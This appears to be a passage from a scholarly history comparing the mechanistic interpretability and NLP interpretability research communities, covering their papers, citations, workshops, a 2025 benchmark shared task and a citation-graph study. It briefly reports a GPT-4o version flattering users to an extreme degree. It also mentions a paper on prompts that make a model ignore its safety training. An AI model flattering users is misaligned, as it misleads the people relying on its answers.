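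One survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), did retell the history, with some changes. It describes an NLP interpretability community that "unfolded" as advanced transformers drew attention to language models, while MI was developing separately on blogs. Saphra and Wiegreffe had dated the NLP work to 2016, before transformers existed and four years before Olah's term. A newcomer who read only the 2025 survey could easily miss that the NLP community came first, which was the point of the complaints. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do say, however, that probing long predates MI.

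Kowalska and Kwaśnicka are also more optimistic about the outcome. They say that the clash led to a productive dialogue and encouraged both communities to integrate their methods, but they give no examples. They add that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe had titled a section "We are all mechanistic now". This affected their own literature search, because many researchers who do relevant work may not use the term, and a search for it would miss them.

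On the forums, the broad technical sense seems to have become standard. The 2026 post *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* explains to newcomers that "mech interp" once meant reverse engineering and now means almost any use of a model's internals to understand its behaviour. It jokingly calls anything written before 2024 an ancient text. When one reader doubted that people applied the term to linear probes, another pointed to the posters at that year's ICML workshop. A commenter recommended Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper as a "must-read" on the field's origins, so at least some forum readers knew the NLP side of the history.

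Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that MI inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units could produce thought. Sharkey lists Yun and colleagues' dictionary-learning paper, which appeared at an NLP workshop, among the precedents from that tradition. The post cites NLP work but does not treat NLP interpretability as a separate tradition in MI's history.

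A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* objected that Sharkey had left out explainable AI research by people outside the rationalist community around LessWrong. The commenter asked why MI researchers mostly ignored work from outside their own group, and suggested that reading more widely in interpretable machine learning and causal discovery would be easier than turning to neuroscience. Casper had made a similar complaint two years earlier, and neither complaint was specifically about NLP.

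In a reply to another reader, Sharkey thought that knowing more computational neuroscience might have saved MI researchers some time, but not a huge amount. Sharkey did not make a similar estimate for NLP, where earlier researchers had studied the same kind of model and had already published tests for some of the same mistakes.

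## Two papers that set a shared agenda

A team that included Belinkov and an Anthropic researcher posted a survey of research on model internals three months before Saphra and Wiegreffe published their account of the split. Two months after that account, 29 researchers posted a long list of the field's unsolved problems. The survey and the list each have authors from both communities, so their citations can help show whether people who write together also draw on the same literature.

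### What a mediator is

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts studies by the part of the model that the researcher examined or changed. It calls this part the mediator, because some of the input's effect on the output passes through it. A mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a direction across many neurons. Its importance is its indirect effect, which is how much the output changes when the experimenter changes the mediator's value. Vig and colleagues had already used this measure.

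Directions are harder to find, but they can give a cleaner answer. Suppose two neurons have values of 6 and 4 on "The key", and 9 and 11 on "The old cabinets". The model reads grammatical number from the difference between them, which is 2 for the singular and −2 for the plural. Their sum encodes something unrelated, such as the topic. Copying only the first neuron from the plural phrase gives 9 and 4, a difference of 5, so the model becomes more confident that the subject is singular. Copying both neurons makes the subject plural but also changes the topic. Changing only the difference gives 4 and 6, which makes the subject plural and leaves the sum at 10.

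A researcher who tested only single neurons here would misunderstand how the model handles plurals. But the difference between two neurons is not a ready-made component of the model, so researchers have to learn the weights that define this direction, using a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a method such as DAS.

### One classification for both communities

The final version, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), appeared in the ACL's journal *Computational Linguistics*. It includes a table that matches each type of mediator with the methods for searching over it. Researchers can test every neuron or head individually, but testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since even 20 neurons form more than a million groups. The number of possible directions is infinite, so researchers have to use training to find the useful ones.

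This groups probes and sparse autoencoders together as ways to find directions. Mueller and colleagues recommend following up either method with interventions, because both can return a direction that only correlates with a concept. The table below uses their categories and some of their examples, though they do not divide the examples by community.

| Mediator | Main advantage | Main drawback | Examples from NLPI | Examples from the MI community |
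|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers and their main blocks | Few to search | Hard to interpret | Hewitt and Manning's probe for sentence structure | None |
| Neurons and attention heads | Countable and fairly precise | Often respond to unrelated things | Vig's study of gender bias, Finlayson's of subject–verb agreement | None |
| Directions and other subspaces | Precise and easier to interpret | Need training, and may not reflect the original model | Ravfogel's work on directions found with probes | Bricken's and Cunningham's autoencoders |

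The two communities share only the last row. None of the ten studies that the original table lists for layers, neurons and heads came from the MI community. The text does more to combine research from the two communities. Its discussion of attention heads cites Vig's work alongside Anthropic's on induction heads, and raises the same two difficulties for both. A single head usually has several functions, and when an experimenter disables one head, others may compensate. Readers from either community learn that these problems affect both MI work on circuits and older NLP studies.

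### A history that starts in 1986

Mueller and colleagues begin their history with the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. The three researchers inspected every weight and activation of a small network to see what rules it had learned, and the survey calls this arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. In the 1990s researchers extracted rules and decision trees from networks automatically. As networks grew, these methods produced too many rules to read, and visualisation became more popular. Probing spread in the late 2010s because models like BERT worked very well and researchers did not know why.

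According to the survey, criticism of probes then pushed researchers towards interventions. The preprint says this criticism "likely encouraged" the change, and the journal version drops "likely" without citing new evidence. The claim fits Vig and colleagues, who wanted causal evidence that probes could not provide, but it fits the MI community less well because Olah's group came to language models from work on images.

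This history leaves out MI's founding work, Olah's Circuits thread, which gave the community its name. It runs from early interventions on neurons, one of them presented at BlackboxNLP in 2018, through Vig's 2020 paper to Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformers. Two senior members of the mostly academic team behind it had helped carry out the early interventions. Critics had accused MI researchers of a similar omission, saying they started the story too late and left out NLP.

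The two versions also label the same research differently. In 2024 Mueller and colleagues described experiments from 2017 and 2018 as the first signs of "our current wave of causal interpretability". In the journal article they changed "causal" to "mechanistic", both in this description and in the title. They also relabelled Vig's paper from "initial causal interpretability work" to early mechanistic work. This is an example of the relabelling that Saphra and Wiegreffe had noticed among NLP researchers.

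The new label also made the definition less consistent. In their introduction, Mueller and colleagues equate mechanistic interpretability with extracting causal graphs from a model. A footnote to that sentence extends the term to any study that tries to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour through its internal components. This includes ordinary probing studies, which the first definition excludes.

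### The authors of "Open Problems"

Sharkey and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* to say what the field should do next. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, produced it for the funder Schmidt Sciences. The authors' affiliations were as follows:

| Type of institution | Authors | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | Anthropic (3), Google DeepMind (2), Goodfire, Leap Laboratories |
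| Safety organisations and other independent groups | 13 | Apollo Research (6), Decode Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, MATS, METR, Pr(AI)²R Group, Timaeus |
| Universities | 9 | MIT (3), Northeastern (2), Harvard, Melbourne, Tel Aviv, and one author shared by King's College London and Imperial College London |

One of the three people listed at Anthropic did the work before joining. The clearest representatives of NLP are Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, who studies how transformers store and recall facts, and Atticus Geiger, whose early work on interventions appeared at BlackboxNLP. Casper is also an author. The paper still counts as mechanistic interpretability under Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, which classifies a paper by its lead authors.

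### What it counts as mechanistic, and whom it credits

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three lines of research. The first is building models that are easy to understand from the start, such as small decision trees. The second is explaining single decisions, for instance by showing which words led a model to reject a job application. The third, mechanistic interpretability, is studying how a model solves a whole class of problems. Their early examples of this third line are two studies of image models, one by Olah's group and one by David Bau's. Their recent examples include NLP papers, so a newcomer could conclude that language researchers joined late.

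The paper then describes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts and then study what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept, such as "plural", and look for the part that represents it. Most probing is concept-based. The paper presents reverse engineering as necessary because models may not use human concepts. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) learned a method based on waves, which researchers recognised only after studying the network.

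The credit they give NLP varies by topic. They say plainly that probes came from NLP and cite 2015 papers by Köhn and Gupta. For causal interventions, they list Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers before Meng's work and the forum post on causal scrubbing. For the idea that models represent concepts as directions, they cite the 2013 research on word embeddings among other sources.

Sharkey et al. give no such history for sparse dictionary learning. When they introduce it, they cite only work from the MI community, starting in 2021. They cite Yun's earlier dictionary-learning paper elsewhere, but only as evidence that a representation may extend over several layers. Sharkey listed the same paper among the field's precedents in a forum post that year, so the omission did not come from ignorance, at least on the lead author's part.

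Mueller and colleagues leave a similar gap in their citations. Their passage on sparse autoencoders credits Sharkey's and Cunningham's teams but does not mention Yun or Subramanian, even though Belinkov and other NLP researchers are coauthors. They do cite earlier NLP work when discussing neurons that respond to unrelated things, mentioning Arora's 2018 paper on word senses before Anthropic's work on superposition.

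### What changed before publication

*Open Problems* appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general machine-learning journal, in September 2025. Sharkey and colleagues kept the preprint's definition of the field, added a table of methods and a summary figure, and cited Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, which had come out after the preprint.

Many of the other new references come from explainable AI, the older field that produced saliency maps. For example, the authors added several techniques for measuring how input features act together, such as two words that change a prediction only when both are present. They also added a paragraph urging researchers to try alternatives to sparse dictionary learning, including methods that decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.

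Journal review may have prompted these additions, though the authors do not say so. The account of dictionary learning still leaves out the earlier work on language. Formal publication gave outsiders a chance to point out missing literature, but reviewers for a general journal may not know the ACL literature.

Mueller and colleagues' changes matter more for contact between the communities. They added criteria for judging a mediator, including whether it explains many inputs and whether it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. The preprint had reported that removing sparse autoencoder features worked better than removing neurons for making a classifier less biased. The journal version keeps that result but adds evidence against sparse autoencoders from a 2025 study, in which directions found with labelled data steered models much better than autoencoder features did.

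### Which paper asks more of its readers

A mechanistic interpretability researcher can use *The Quest for the Right Mediator* without changing goals. The causal vocabulary takes some learning, but the paper covers circuits, attention heads and autoencoders under their familiar names. The main practical demand is that someone who has found an interesting autoencoder feature must still show that changing it affects the model's behaviour, and should consider whether a simpler method would have found something as good.

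*Open Problems* is more demanding for an NLP researcher. Much of its technical discussion concerns how to split a network into its true parts, a question that someone studying how models handle grammar may never have needed to consider. Several pages cover the shortcomings of sparse dictionary learning. In one experiment, replacing some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to account for everything a model does, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether the model represents plurals.

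The intended uses also differ. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and to turn technical results into tools for AI policy. NLP researchers can contribute without sharing those aims, but they would have to accept them to agree with the paper's priorities.

### Joint authorship as evidence

The paper by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, so it can cite both the MI and NLP literatures even if no single author has read both. It warns that the text is a synthesis by Apollo Research and does not necessarily reflect any individual author's views. It cites four papers led by Geva, a co-author who may have supplied them. These would be counted as citations from an MI paper to NLP work, but they might equally be an NLP researcher citing her own work.

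The two papers also share two authors, David Bau and Eric Todd, both at Northeastern. When Sharkey and colleagues cite the 2024 survey and remark that causal approaches have not yet produced a standard set of mediators, Bau and Todd are commenting on their own work.

A passage would be better evidence if it used a finding from one community to change a conclusion about the other's methods. *Open Problems* has one good candidate. MI researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Sharkey and colleagues warn against trusting such labels, citing a 2021 study of BERT by Tolga Bolukbasi and others. In that study, people interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. The warning applies directly to how researchers interpret sparse autoencoders. But Martin Wattenberg co-wrote the BERT study, *Toy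 Models of Superposition* and *Open Problems*, so the finding may have reached *Open Problems* through an author who already belonged to both communities.

Another passage cites NLP studies showing that attention patterns can mislead. These studies support the authors' view that attention heads are not a network's natural parts. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, however, because the authors had already argued for it from an MI forum post about a head with several functions.

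Mechanistic interpretability also influenced NLP. Sharkey and colleagues report that one autoencoder feature classified sentences in CoLA, an NLP dataset about grammatical acceptability, more accurately than the dataset's official labels. This would give NLP researchers who use those labels to score models a reason to check them.

In the journal version of their survey, Mueller and colleagues apply a lesson from probing to DAS, which trains a search tool to find the direction along which a model stores something. Their example is a model that adds numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the model stores "carry the one" along some direction. If so, switching off the carry in 13 + 8 should change the answer from 21 to 11. But the search tool might learn to carry by itself instead of finding where the model does it. Mueller and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, who raised the same worry about probes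 in 2019. The preprint mentioned only the general risks of trained methods. The journal version makes real use of the older work, although DAS came from Geiger's group, which was already close to that work.

The strongest case is an experiment that several of the same people ran together. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Belinkov, Bau, Mueller and two others built circuits out of autoencoder features and ranked the features by their estimated indirect effects. They estimated these effects from slopes to avoid testing each feature separately. If raising a feature by one unit raises the score by 0.2, and the planned swap would lower the feature by three units, the estimated fall in the score is 0.6. The work needed both the MI community's dictionaries and the causal measure that Vig had brought to language models.

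Both agenda papers also call for shared benchmarks, and Mueller led the work on one, *MIB*, which was released in 2025 and covers four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks compares sparse autoencoders, a method popular in the MI community, with DAS, a method from Geiger's group, under the same conditions. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that *MIB* measures only how faithful and compact an explanation is, not whether the explanation holds for unfamiliar inputs.

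That omission may matter because a weakness in a measure that came to language models through NLP is also a weakness in the MI community's circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a 2026 paper, treats the search for circuits as a problem built on causal mediation analysis. It reports that a component's measured effect varies widely when researchers calculate it from single inputs, and that methods for finding circuits amplify the variation.

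## Workshops and conference venues shared by the two communities

Workshops reach a wider group than co-authorship, which involves only people who have already chosen to work together. Anyone who submits to the other community's workshop has to satisfy its reviewers.

### The 2023 panel

In 2023 Belinkov publicly asked MI researchers to submit their work to NLP venues. Belinkov wrote that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. Belinkov also argued that "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow", even for people who disagreed with other approaches. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, ACL venues had struggled to attract MI researchers, who preferred machine-learning conferences and their own new workshops.

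BlackboxNLP met in Singapore in December 2023 and invited MI researchers to a panel, where they discussed the divide between MI and NLP model analysis. The programme in BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) lists the panel in the last hour of the day, after the closing remarks and awards. The morning included a talk on the Othello probing study by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. The committee that reviewed the papers included John Hewitt, who had helped devise control tasks for probes, and Yanai Elazar, who had helped invent amnesic probing, so it was very well placed to notice if a paper on probes ignored the probing literature.

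### The ACL's preprint rule

One obstacle was an ACL rule meant to keep reviewing anonymous. From a month before a conference's submission deadline until the decision, authors could not post their paper online under their names. Papers already online were exempt, but a team that finished an experiment two weeks before the deadline had to choose between posting the paper and submitting it. This was a drawback for people who were used to posting results on a forum within days and getting most of their feedback there. The ACL dropped the rule in early 2024.

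Saphra and Wiegreffe call the policy a discouraging factor. BlackboxNLP published one full paper by Nanda in 2023, and four by Nanda, his Google DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy, or both in 2024. This increase is weak evidence for their claim, because three of the four 2024 papers had been online since 2023 and would have been allowed under the old rule too.

BlackboxNLP accepts two-page abstracts as well as full papers. According to the call for BlackboxNLP (2024), the abstracts can describe work that has already appeared outside NLP and need not be anonymous. An MI researcher could therefore have reached an NLP audience with little extra work. Habit and career incentives probably mattered more than the rule did.

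### New workshops in 2024

The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held in Vienna in July 2024, was the first academic workshop devoted to the field. Its organisers accepted 93 papers. They wrote on the workshop's page that there seemed to be "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", with slightly different notation and terminology, and that they wanted to bring the two together. The split between industry and academia differs from the one between MI and NLPI, since many MI researchers are academics and Google employs plenty of NLP researchers, but the two splits overlap a good deal.

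The workshop involved people from both communities. Nanda, Max Tegmark of MIT and Fazl Barez of Oxford organised it with Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who publish regularly at ACL venues, and two doctoral students at Berkeley. Chris Olah spoke by video. Saphra sat on the panel with Geiger, Conmy and Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, four months before *Mechanistic?* appeared.

At the mechanistic interpretability (MI) community's main workshop, the call for papers may have mattered more than who was invited. The organizers used it to ask where MI adds value "in a fair comparison with e.g. linear probing or finetuning baselines". NLP researchers had complained the year before that safety researchers were leaving out such baselines.

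Two other meetings that year had similar aims. One was a one-day meeting in Boston in August, with David Bau and Tegmark as senior organisers. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) describes it as a workshop for academic and industry researchers in the region. Participants needed only a 500-word abstract, and the work could be unfinished or already published. This made the meeting easy to attend but left little room for references in the abstracts.

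The other meeting was a December workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It aimed to connect "classical interpretability research" with methods for today's large models, according to the call posted by Yadav (2024) in *NeurIPS'24 Workshop*. Its topics included mechanistic interpretability, healthcare applications and the legal need for explanations. "Classical" here refers to interpretable machine learning in general. The workshop therefore addressed Casper's complaint about neglected fields more directly than it did the complaint from NLP.

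### Speakers and authors

Inviting someone from the other community to speak is easy, and neither the speaker nor the audience has to cite different work afterwards. Publishing in the other community's proceedings is harder because its members review the paper, but people who later search that community's literature will find it.

After Catherine Olsson of Anthropic spoke at BlackboxNLP in 2022, the workshop's six invited speakers up to 2025 all worked at universities or public research institutes, and none came from a safety organisation or an AI company. But MI and safety researchers had begun to publish papers there. The table counts full papers with at least one author who was already well known in either area.

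| Edition | Submissions | Full papers accepted | Abstracts accepted | Full papers by well-known MI or safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 29 | 17 | 1 (Nanda and Wattenberg) |
| 2024 | 91 | 35 | 18 | 4 (Nanda, Conmy or both) |
| 2025 | 99 | 28 | 26 | 2 (Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen; Casper) |

These figures range from 3% to 11% of the full papers, with no steady rise. They are minimums, because a count based on familiar names misses students who came through safety training programmes.

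At BlackboxNLP 2024, a Google DeepMind team presented Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models. Training so many had been too expensive for most researchers outside industry, so the collection was something useful the MI community could offer NLP researchers. The talk was in the same half-hour session as Saphra and Wiegreffe's.

Another of the 2024 papers studied sentiment, a long-standing topic in NLP. Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth, Geiger and Nanda found a single direction in a model's activations that distinguishes positive from negative text. They tested it on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard NLP dataset. Removing the direction everywhere cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half the total effect. Commas have no sentiment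 of their own, so the model had apparently stored a summary of the preceding words there.

The best example from BlackboxNLP (2025) is Circuit-Tracer, a free software library for drawing the kind of graphs that Anthropic had used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and Ameisen wrote the paper with Mateusz Piotrowski and Michael Hanna, an NLP researcher who reviewed for BlackboxNLP every year from 2023 to 2025. Casper also published at this NLP workshop in 2025, two years after accusing safety researchers of ignoring neighbouring fields. That paper is about which features of a prompt make a model ignore its safety training.

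Exchange between the two communities depends heavily on a few people. As of March 2026, Neel Nanda's page in the ACL Anthology, the online library of the Association for Computational Linguistics, listed four papers, one from 2023 and three from 2024. All four appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop.

### The 2025 shared task

In a shared task, organisers set a problem and a scoring method, and teams compete to solve the problem. NLP researchers have long used shared tasks to compare methods. BlackboxNLP ran one in 2025 based on *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and the results.

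In the first track, teams had to find circuits for a given model and task. They uploaded either an importance score for every component or nine circuits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The organisers ran each circuit on test sentences the teams had not seen, replacing everything outside the circuit with its values from a contrasting prompt. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived. This measure, called faithfulness, is the fraction that Zhang and Nanda had used for a single patch, applied to a whole circuit. It is 0% when every component is replaced and 100% for the full model.

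A circuit can also score above 100%, because some components push against the right answer. If the preference is 4 in the full model and −2 with every component replaced, a circuit that leaves those components out might reach 6.4, for a faithfulness of 8.4 / 6, or 140%. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so *MIB* has two measures based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve counts the extra 40% as an improvement, while the area between the curve and 100% counts it as an error, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

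On the second measure, which is easier to interpret, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75 for GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Circuits would get this score if they recovered nothing until they contained half the model and then improved steadily up to the full model (0.5 + 0.25). The best entries scored 0.02, the same as recovering nothing below 2% of the model and everything above it.

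In the second track, teams had to find where a model stores a particular variable. They uploaded a function that converts an activation into new coordinates, another that converts it back, and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. Suppose the variable is a city's continent. The organisers run the model on a prompt about Paris but copy in the chosen coordinates from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now output Asia when asked for the continent, but still output France when asked for the country. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy that Geiger's group had used.

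According to BlackboxNLP (2025), teams could enter the final ranking by covering only the three combinations of model and task that needed the least compute, which made room for teams with limited resources. The organisers and the benchmark's creators judged entries on novelty and effectiveness, and accepted reports appeared in the workshop's proceedings.

Four teams entered a total of ten methods. In the first track, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined the importance scores from several existing methods. On GPT-2, its best version scored 2.43 on the first measure, against 2.30 for the best existing method. Yaniv Nikankin's team recalculated the scores on repeated samples of the data and dropped connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Their approach did well on the second measure in most settings, but on one multiple-choice task it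 scored 0.45, worse than an existing method's 0.09. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

The benchmark's baselines in the second track may interest MI researchers more. On the continent question with Google's Gemma 2 model, DAS succeeded in 75% of swaps on average across layers, ordinary neurons in 66%, and sparse autoencoder features in 64%. The *MIB* paper reports the same pattern more generally, with autoencoder features no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on examples of the variable, while an autoencoder learns its features without them. This is still a comparison citation in the strict sense.

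The only team in the second track extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the simpler of its two versions raised the continent score from 75% to 84%, but did no better than DAS at finding where the model carries the one in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that, like probes, such flexible functions may learn the variable themselves. They cite a survey of probing by Belinkov, who is also one of their co-authors.

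The list of entrants is weaker evidence of contact between the two communities than the design of the task. All four teams came from universities, and none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a safety organisation. Nikankin's team included two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Belinkov, and two of the other teams shared eight members. The task gave the two communities a common way to measure progress, but in its first year only NLP researchers and their close colleagues used it.

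### An invitation from Goodfire and Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, held a private meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" for academic and industry researchers, and asked participants to write short discussion papers beforehand. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote Geiger's 2020 BlackboxNLP paper, posted a draft online to start a wider discussion.

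Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against most of its critics. Potts's list of successes includes induction heads, which came from Anthropic and inspired better designs for another type of language model, and causal abstraction, which came from Potts's own circle and improved methods for steering models. But Potts largely sides with the sceptics on the link with AI safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required finding a circuit. Potts recommends that the field "diversify away from AI safety".

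Anthropic hosted a guest who doubted one of the main reasons its researchers give for doing this work, which suggests that the two communities were close enough to exchange criticism as well as praise. But the meeting was by invitation, so it could include only people the hosts already knew.

### Do the new workshops compete with BlackboxNLP?

The MI workshop grew after its first edition, moving to NeurIPS in December 2025 and back to ICML, in Seoul, for 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the NeurIPS edition drew more than 600 people. They planned the 2026 programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Roughly, the first uses a model's internals for practical tasks, and the second tries to reverse engineer the model fully. Both organisers have links to NLP researchers. Andrew Lee wrote the Othello paper with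 Nanda, and Iván Arcuschin co-wrote *MIB*. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues had also started a separate workshop, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, at the main computer-vision conference.

A large workshop for MI could worsen the separation between the two communities, because MI researchers would have less reason to submit to BlackboxNLP and NLP reviewers would not see their work. The 2025 paper deadlines support this concern, since they were only a week apart. BlackboxNLP's was 15 August, and the announced deadline for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) was 22 August.

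The publication rules also favour the newer workshop. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* explains that a full paper there counts as published and cannot be published elsewhere, which is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to get the same paper into ICML or NeurIPS. Papers at the MI workshop do not count as published. In 2026 the workshop welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted or that NeurIPS was still reviewing, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026).

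BlackboxNLP's submissions rose by half between 2023 and 2025, though, which suggests that the new workshops were not drawing papers away from it. In the last year, full papers fell from 35 to 28, while abstracts, which authors can still publish elsewhere, rose from 18 to 26. More people may have been saving their full papers for other conferences, or the reviewers may just have been stricter. And because interpretability as a whole was growing quickly, BlackboxNLP could have gained submissions while its share of the field's work shrank.

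NLP researchers also take their work to MI workshops and machine learning conferences. Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov presented a paper on finding circuits at the 2024 MI workshop, and its method became one of the baselines in the shared task. *MIB* went to ICML rather than to an ACL conference. Belinkov had asked MI researchers to come to NLP venues, but some of the contact since then has happened because NLP researchers went to MI venues. This can work if MI workshops recruit reviewers who know the older literature. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the MI workshop both asked for volunteer reviewers, so NLP researchers could offer to review.

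The main ACL conferences are a harder test of overlap between the two communities than BlackboxNLP, because few people attend them mainly for interpretability. By 2026 at least one paper with a safety-affiliated author had appeared there. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026), co-written by Barez, an organiser of the first MI workshop, is addressed to the MI community but was published in the proceedings of NLP's main conference. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third study which found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. It proposes a public platform where researchers could post criticisms, failed replications and corrections at any time, and a system for tracing which earlier arguments each claim depends on.

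## A citation graph of interpretability research in NLP

Citation data can cover a whole field, while workshop programmes record a few hundred people at most. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest citation study of interpretability in NLP. The team wanted to test the criticism that interpretability research rarely helps anyone build better models and therefore has little effect on the rest of NLP. They presented the results in November 2024 at EMNLP, one of the two leading NLP conferences along with ACL's annual meeting. Mor Geva, one of the five authors, had helped organise the first MI workshop that summer.

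The study covers what these conferences call "interpretability and analysis". Mosbach and colleagues define this as any work that aims to understand more deeply how NLP systems behave or what happens inside them. This includes probing, activation patching, and papers that only test a model's answers.

### Building the graph

The researchers started with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023. They used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect every paper that these cite and every paper that cites them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Semantic Scholar also automatically estimates whether a paper cites a work for background, to use its methods or to compare results, and whether the work was "highly influential" on that paper.

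Every citation in the graph has an ACL or EMNLP paper on at least one end. The starting papers contain 374,857 references and receive 469,580 citations. These add up to 58,061 more than the graph's total because citations between starting papers are counted twice. The graph doesn't include a NeurIPS paper's citation of an Anthropic article, even when both are in the graph.

Conferences sort submissions into tracks, such as dialogue or machine translation. Track names changed often, so the team merged them into 27. Interpretability has had its own track since 2020. The track grew from 90 accepted papers that year to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout. With 477 papers in total, it was the sixth largest.

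Most papers in the graph never went through an ACL or EMNLP track, so Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. They used labelled papers from 2020 to 2023, plus BlackboxNLP papers as extra examples of interpretability. Some tracks were too hard to tell apart, so they kept 11 and put everything else under "Other". The classifier's F1 score was 0.61 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of papers given a label that belong under it) with recall (the share of papers belonging under a label that are given it). The score is low partly because many papers could reasonably go in more than one track.

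The classifier did better when it only had to recognise interpretability. It correctly classified 82 of 105 papers that survey respondents had suggested (78.1%) and 488 of 556 that two of the authors had checked by hand (87.8%). The second figure overstates its performance because most of the 556 papers were on other subjects. On this set, the classifier never labelled a paper on another subject as interpretability (precision 1.0), but it missed more than half of the interpretability papers (recall 0.42).

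Mosbach and colleagues say that missing some papers makes their positive findings conservative, but it may inflate one of them. If the classifier mistakes an interpretability paper for a machine-learning paper, that paper's citations to other interpretability work will look like interest from outside the field.

### The citation success index

Average citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers attract most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues instead used a measure from Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, who designed it to compare journals. It is the probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B, with ties counting as half:

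S = Σ [P_A(more than c) + ½ P_A(exactly c)] × P_B(exactly c)

The sum runs over every possible number of citations c, and each P is the fraction of a group's papers with that many. Suppose group A has papers with 0, 3 and 10 citations, and group B has papers with 0, 2 and 5. A wins five of the nine possible pairings and ties one, so the index is 5.5 / 9, or 61%. If A's best paper had 10,000 citations instead of 10, A's average would rise from about 4 to more than 3,300, but the index would still be 61%.

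In 2010 the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section A* had a higher impact factor (average recent citations per article) than *Nature* because of one article with 6,890 citations that year. Its next most cited article had 21. Milojević and colleagues found that a random article from the journal had only a 5% chance of having more citations than one from *Nature*.

An interpretability paper published in 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper from the same year. This is a small advantage, similar to the one *Nature* had over *Science* (56%). The figure is typically about 70% for a journal with twice the impact factor of another. Interpretability also did well against most other tracks, and in 2023 only ethics and large language models had an advantage over it.

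### Who cites interpretability papers

Most of these citations came from other subfields. Mosbach and colleagues checked this using only papers with an official track, to avoid relying on the classifier. Interpretability papers received 2,283 citations within this set, of which 846 came from other interpretability papers and 1,437 (63%) came from other subfields.

That sounds more outward-looking than it is. Interpretability papers make up about 7% of the papers with an official track, so about 93% of their citations would come from outside if authors cited without regard to subject. Every track favours its own work, though, and interpretability was near the middle on this measure. Interest also varied widely in the same check, with 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models going to interpretability, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

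The team also wanted to know whether interpretability papers connect different parts of NLP, for which they used betweenness centrality. Take any two papers, i and j, and find the shortest chains of citations that link them. The betweenness of paper k adds up, over all such pairs, the fraction of those chains that pass through k:

betweenness of k = Σ (shortest paths from i to j through k) / (all shortest paths from i to j)

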